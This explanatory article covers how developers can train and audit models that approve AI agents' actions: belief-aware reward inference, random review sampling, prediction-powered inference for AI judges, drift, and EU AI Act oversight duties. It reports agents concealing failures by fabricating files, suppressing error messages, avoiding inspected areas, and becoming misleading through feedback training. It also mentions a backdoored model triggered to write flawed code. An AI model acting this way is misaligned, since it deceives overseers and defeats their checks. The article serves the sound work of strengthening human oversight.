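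Both options were reasonable each time, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent. The researchers had also made the agent's preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary work. But if a developer used these decisions as training data about the analysts' preferences, an approval model would learn many preferences that came from a coin toss. It could then predict the analysts' next decisions accurately, as long as they kept working with the same agent.

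TecnoAndroid also describes a July 2026 study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which the researchers deliberately made every AI suggestion wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. With the AI's suggestions, people admitted ignorance much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. These results show that a person's confidence can be a poor sign that their approval is informed, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people in normal use.

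### Reporting what is true or what a person would believe

An agent may have information that would change the overseer's mind. A developer could try to train a second program, a reporter, to read the agent's internal state and answer questions about it. But the reporter might learn to give the answers people expect instead of true ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

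Suppose the assistant's internal state encodes the fact that one of the 60 drafts has no other copy. The developer trains a reporter to answer the question "Will anyone lose work?" using 1,000 past cases labelled by the manager, who got 20 of them wrong. A reporter that always gives the true answer matches 98% of her labels, while one that predicts what she would believe matches all of them. Training to fit the labels therefore favours the reporter that repeats her mistakes.

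The developer could remove every case that she might have got wrong. Both reporters would then fit the remaining labels perfectly, so which one training produces would depend on something else, such as which is easier for the learning algorithm to find. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two reporters disagree only when the manager is mistaken, which is when the developer most needs the truth.

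Better labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. If someone opens all 60 files and searches for other copies, the developer can identify cases where a quick look gives the wrong answer. A reporter that predicts the manager's quick opinion would fail on those cases. But a reporter that predicts the opinion of the person who searched would pass, even though it would be wrong whenever that person missed something.

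Lang and colleagues write that people who can't see what happened need some way to ask the AI about it before they can give accurate feedback. In 2024 they described how to do this as an unsolved problem, and noted that it may require translating the AI's concepts into ones that people use.

Wen and colleagues tested one possible solution, a probe, which is a simple program that reads a model's internal activity to detect flawed outputs. The probe would correctly rank a flawed output against a sound one 99.3% of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. But it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through training on human feedback.

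This was one kind of probe on small models, so other methods may work better. These models may also have had no hidden knowledge to find. A model can learn that a certain style of argument earns approval without representing the answer as false. In that case, even a perfect reporter would not reveal the error, and the developer would need an independent check of the answer.

### Inferring values from ratings and beliefs

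Lang and Forré instead propose modeling what the evaluators believed when they gave their ratings. If evaluators praised the robot hand because they thought it was holding the ball, their praise is evidence that they value the hand holding the ball. The developer can then reward actual grasping, even though the hand in the video never grasped anything.

Their theory describes each course of events by its features, such as whether the folder is tidy and whether someone lost work. It uses three lists of numbers: how strongly each feature is really present (λ), how strongly the evaluator believes it is present (ε), and how much the evaluator values it (w). The rating and the real value are then:

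rating = Σ ε<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>

real value = Σ λ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>

The developer uses the ratings and the model of beliefs to find w, then applies w to what really happened.

Suppose the manager rates two tidy folders. Each is missing a document that someone needed, but she notices the problem in only one of them.

| | Really tidy | Work really lost | Believed tidy | Work believed lost | Her rating |
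|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder with the missing report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Folder with a missing invoice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 |

If the developer ignores her beliefs, the two folders have the same features but different ratings, and the model that fits them most closely gives both the average, −3. With the belief model, the rating of +2 is for tidiness alone, so tidiness is worth 2. The rating of −8 is for tidiness and lost work together, so lost work is worth −10. The folder she misjudged is therefore worth 2 − 10 = −8, the rating she would have given it had she known the report was missing.

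This works only because she noticed the missing invoice. Without that folder, the data would show that tidiness is worth 2 but contain nothing about lost work. A weight of −10 on lost work would fit the data, and so would +10, which would reward an assistant for losing files. Lang and Forré describe a similar case, in which a programmer overlooks a security flaw in the only sample that has one. A reward model that favours security flaws is consistent with all the programmer's ratings. If the programmer also rates one sample in which they notice a flaw, the ambiguity disappears.

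Under their general condition, the developer can recover the values if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw, where the weights can be positive or negative. For example, if the evaluator believed they saw both tidy folders and tidy folders with lost work, subtracting the first from the second isolates lost work. In practice, the evaluator has to recognise every important kind of harm at least some of the time, and in enough different circumstances to separate it from other features.

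Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. If the developer already knows that the manager minds losing a colleague's work exactly as much as losing her own, the manager needs to notice only one kind of loss. But the developer has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the ratings.

### If the belief model is wrong

With an incorrect belief model, a developer can infer the opposite of what the evaluator meant. Suppose the manager minds very much about losing work, but she doesn't notice the loss and honestly gives +2 both to the folder with the missing report and to a tidy folder that has lost nothing. If the developer wrongly assumes that she noticed, the equal ratings suggest that she doesn't mind losing work.

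Lang and colleagues proved that a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided the correct belief model would leave no ambiguity about those values. The proof applies to their earlier version of the theory, in which the evaluator assigns a probability to each course of events. The size of the error in the inferred values also depends on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs distinguish the relevant events.

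The folder example illustrates both parts of this result. If the developer assumes that the manager's belief that the invoice was missing had a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, the weight on lost work becomes −10 / 0.9, or about −11.1, which is close to the correct −10. Now suppose she only faintly suspected a loss, with a strength of 0.1, so she rated the folder +1. If the developer assumes a strength of 0.05, the weight becomes −20, twice its true size. This error of 0.05 distorts the weight more than the earlier error of 0.1 because the new rating contains so little information about lost work.

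Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need the exact belief model. A broader model works if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. But a broader model may allow more explanations of the same ratings, and the guarantee applies only if the ratings still fit only a single answer. Lang and Forré leave approximate versions of the theory to future work.

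Even a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to identify the best action. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on their installation examples with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training produced the wrong action in all four tests. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best action in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the right answer.

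In the remaining test, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. The true value of each is 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed fit the ratings just as well. An agent trained on a reward model with those values learns to suppress errors every time.

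### Using language models to represent beliefs

Nobody can write down everything a person believes about a complicated task. Lang and Forré therefore suggest using a language model's internal activity as the list of features:

1. An evaluator sees part of the record of what an agent did and rates it.
2. A language model reads the same part, and the developer records its internal activity as a long list of numbers.
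3. The developer finds weights that predict the ratings from those numbers.
4. To score new behaviour, a language model reads the full record, and the developer applies the same weights to its internal activity.

If the evaluator's only limitation is missing information, the developer can use the same language model in the second and fourth steps. The main change from ordinary training is then that the reward model learns only from what the evaluator saw. In the folder example, the reward model would learn from the list of remaining files and later score the complete record of what the assistant deleted.

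The method is harder to use when the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it. The language model in the second step has to overlook what the person would overlook. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it from training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model may imitate a person's answers while its internal activity still reflects things the person would overlook, and an earlier version may overlook different things than a person would.

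They did not test the proposal. It relies on evidence that language models often represent human concepts in a form that a simple weighted sum can pick out, and it assumes a model capable enough to recognise harms that people miss.

The problem of the two reporters can also arise in this design. The model may have an internal feature for "a person would be pleased with this". A weight on that feature would predict the manager's ratings just as accurately as separate weights on tidiness and lost work. When the model later read the full record, the feature could still be strong for a folder whose missing report she would never notice, and the system would approve the deletion. Lang and Forré's condition excludes this case by requiring all weights that fit the ratings to agree about what really happened. Meeting that condition would require ratings from cases where what pleases people differs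 from what they value, and where someone has noticed the difference.

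## Checking that the model still speaks for people

The office manager never found out about the missing report, so no one could use her records to correct an approval model that allows such deletions. To catch errors like this, someone has to review cases that looked fine. Before the model starts deciding on its own, a developer can compare its trial decisions with ones people made carefully, as Anthropic advises for Claude Ship. After that, people need to keep reviewing a sample of its decisions.

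### Reviewing random cases

The sample should include actions the model approved. Users tend to complain about needless blocks, but a false approval can go unnoticed for months. Choosing cases at random also makes it harder for an agent to exploit gaps in the review. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file. They warn that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could confine its problems to those areas.

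Reviewers should decide each case before they see the model's decision, so that it doesn't sway them. They should also work from the raw log of what the agent did, since the agent's summary may leave something out.

Suppose a share p of all actions are false approvals. The chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is:

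p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n

If reviewers find no false approvals in 300 cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This offers almost no reassurance about rare disasters. For example, if one action in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, a sample of 300 will contain no such action 97% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no false approvals.

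The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every false approval. If they catch only half, the bound for 300 clean cases doubles to about 2%. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the bound rises to about 7%.

A developer can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, including 100 deletions. A random sample of 300 would contain about three deletions. The developer could instead review all 100 deletions and a random 200 of the other 9,900 actions. If reviewers find four false approvals among the deletions and one among the rest, the raw rate of 5 in 300 is too high because deletions are overrepresented in the sample. Each of the 200 other cases represents 49.5 actions, so the estimate is 4 + 49.5 = 53.5 false approvals in 10,000, or about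 0.5%. This overall rate is uncertain because most of it depends on a single case, but the developer now knows that the model falsely approved 4% of the deletions.

For harms that occur once in 10,000 actions, developers need planted test cases. They can write requests that the model should refuse, such as deleting a file that has no other copy, and submit them without carrying them out. If the model refuses all 300 of these test requests, it probably approves fewer than 1% of similar requests. If such requests make up one in 10,000 real actions, the model would wrongly approve fewer than about one action in a million.

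This reasoning works only if planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of artificial data leaks than of real overeager actions. Developers also can't plant a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, so they still need the random sample.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

A second model, or AI judge, can re-examine far more decisions than people can, but its errors will bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to correct this bias with a small number of human labels.

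Suppose a gate has approved a large number of actions, and the developer wants to know what share of them people would reject on considered judgement. The judge examines 10,000 of these actions and objects to 6%. The judge and human reviewers then both examine another 500, chosen at random:

| | Reviewers object | Reviewers accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge objects | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Judge accepts | 17 | 448 | 465 |
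| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The judge objected to 7% of the 500 and the reviewers to 9%, so the judge's rate was two points too low. The developer corrects the rate from the large sample by the same amount:

6% − (7% − 9%) = 8%

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 9%. The combined estimate is lower because, by chance, the judge flagged a larger share of the 500 cases than of the 10,000.

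The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(V<sub>gap</sub> / 500 + V<sub>judge</sub> / 10,000)

V<sub>gap</sub> is the variance of the difference between the judge's and the reviewers' answers, and V<sub>judge</sub> is the variance of the judge's answers. In this example the margin is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 with the human labels alone. Without the judge, reviewers would have had to label about 810 cases to reach the same precision.

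The amount of human labelling saved depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. With a poor judge, the margin of error can be wider than with human labels alone. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. The developer chooses the weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible, and a weight of zero leaves only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this version to compare automatic scores by how much human labelling they save.

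The judge's verdicts also have to be able to differ from the gate's. If the developer used the gate's own yes-or-no decisions as the verdicts, there would be no objections to any approved action. The estimate would then be 0% − (0% − 9%) = 9%, the same as from the human labels alone.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to AI judges of search results and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product. The paper corrects for the judges' bias statistically, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

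Another correction uses the judge's error rates. In the table, the judge objected to 62% of the actions that reviewers rejected and to 1.5% of those they accepted. The corrected rate is then:

(6% − 1.5%) / (62% − 1.5%) = 7.4%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than using error rates in large samples. But a developer can apply error rates to new cases without collecting new human labels, provided the rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this assumption mild and realistic.

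Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an AI judge can be much better at marking one model's answers than another's. He had AI judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions, and rated each judge on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

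### When tasks or opinions change

A similar failure could occur when a developer updates an agent. Suppose people would reject 8% of the old agent's approved actions and 16% of the new agent's. The new agent describes its work more convincingly, so the judge objects to 31% of its bad actions, compared with 62% of the old agent's. The judge would object to about 6.3% of all the old agent's approved actions and 6.2% of the new agent's. Using the judge's old error rates, the developer would estimate that people reject 8.0% before the update and 7.8% after it, although the true rate had doubled, which fresh human labels would reveal.

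Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in the conditions it works in. The tasks may change, as when the manager starts using the assistant for contracts, or her views may change, perhaps after she loses an important file. To tell these apart, a developer can ask her to judge the same set of cases every few months without seeing her earlier answers. If her answers change by more than her usual inconsistency, her views have probably changed. If they stay the same but the model makes more errors on new cases, the tasks are the more likely cause.

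Drift takes longer to detect with small samples. If 1% of actions are false approvals, reviewers who check 300 actions a month will find three on average. They will find six or more in about 8% of months even if the rate hasn't changed, so a single month with six is only weak evidence that the rate has doubled.

Using the model also changes which human decisions the developer collects. Suppose the model passes 5% of cases to the manager, who refuses 30% of them and would refuse 2% of the rest. She would refuse 3.4% of cases if she saw them all, but 30% of her recent decisions would be refusals. Those decisions would also include none of the actions the model approves with confidence. The developer therefore can't use them as the human sample in prediction-powered inference, because Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the cases people judged and the cases only the model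 judged come from the same population.

### Retraining on the model's own approvals

A developer who has too few human decisions might use the model's past approvals as new training data, which can make an error very hard to correct.

Suppose the manager has reviewed 20 proposed deletions and allowed 16, so a simple model predicts an 80% chance that she will allow the next one. The developer has set the model to approve a deletion automatically when the predicted chance is above 75%. Over the next month the model approves 200 deletions, and the system logs each one as allowed. The record now contains 216 approvals out of 220, so after retraining the predicted chance rises to 98%, although the manager has made no new decisions.

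If she then notices a problem and starts refusing deletions, she would have to refuse 69 before the prediction fell below 75%. If the record held only her own decisions, two refusals would be enough. The developer can prevent this delay by recording who made each decision and leaving the model's approvals out of the training data.

Hurried human approvals can do similar damage, even when the log correctly records who clicked. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on people's approval only if they also check it against independent measures of how well those people oversee the system. They add that training increasingly relies on feedback from AI instead of people, which makes human correction less dependable.

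### Whether reviewers keep their skills

All these checks treat careful human judgement as the standard, so they become less useful if reviewers get worse at judging. Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing automated systems erodes skill. They cite studies linking sustained AI use to poorer critical thinking and less vigilance, and early evidence that people who write essays with language models have reduced brain connectivity. They also warn that newcomers who rely on agents may never learn a task well enough to take over when the agent fails.

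Much of this evidence is only indirectly about oversight. For example, brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how many of an agent's errors a person would catch. In a more relevant study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But they may have taken these shortcuts to save effort, not because they had lost skill. Some kinds of reviewing may even improve people's judgement, as practice possibly did in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

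Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but reply that explanations can be wrong, can bias people towards the agent's answer, and still require attention. They answer a second objection, that better training will make AI systems too reliable to need vigilant oversight, by saying that nobody has demonstrated this.

An approval model could make people better or worse at oversight. It spares them hundreds of routine prompts, which should leave them more attentive. But it also gives them less practice, and they may judge only unusual cases without having followed the ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate reviewers and enforce breaks. They also suggest planting known errors among the cases people review.

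Planted errors help a developer tell whether the model has improved or reviewers are missing more of its mistakes. Suppose reviewers used to find four false approvals in each monthly sample and now find two. If the share of planted errors they catch has also fallen, from 80% to 40%, each sample probably still contains about five false approvals, since 4 / 0.8 and 2 / 0.4 are both 5.

Developers can also track how long reviews take and how often people refuse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, a reviewer whose manager rewards slow reviews can leave a case open longer.

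### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

If the checks go well, a developer can let the model decide more on its own, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends. Its companion report on AI agents calls this graduated autonomy and advises developers to base it on records of an agent's performance instead of fixing the level in advance. People can then move from approving each action to reviewing actions in batches or monitoring the agent as it works.

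The companion report doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but the amount should depend on how much harm an error could do. If a review of 300 file moves finds no false approvals, that might be enough to let the assistant move files unsupervised, because the manager can move them back. The same result for permanent deletions would still be consistent with a false approval rate of almost 1%, which is far too high if one deletion can destroy weeks of work.

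Evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. After an update to the agent or the approval model, a developer should repeat the planted tests and temporarily review more cases. The developer also needs to decide beforehand which results would require a return to human approval, since people may be reluctant to give up the convenience of automated approval later.

### What Article 14 requires

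The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in areas such as recruitment and policing, but an assistant that tidies an office folder would not normally qualify. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that natural persons, meaning human beings, can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

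- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

*EU AI Act human oversight* adds that Article 26(2) gives the organisation using the system duties concerning these people's competence, training, authority and support.

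A model is not a natural person, so its approval can't satisfy Article 14 by itself. But the Article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and those measures can be technical. On this reading, an organisation could use an approval model to block some actions and select others for people to see, provided that people with the necessary skills monitor the whole arrangement and can overrule or stop it. The Article doesn't mention approval models, so a regulator or court might interpret it differently.

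The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is more explicit. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so a model can't replace either of them. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight as a human activity that technology may support, and divides it into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a developer might watch for drift across many scans and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might order retraining. If an approval model takes over some of the case-by-case checks, the people responsible for the system as a whole need access to the model's audit results and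 the authority to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Article 14 doesn't prevent this in practice, because it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as machinery.
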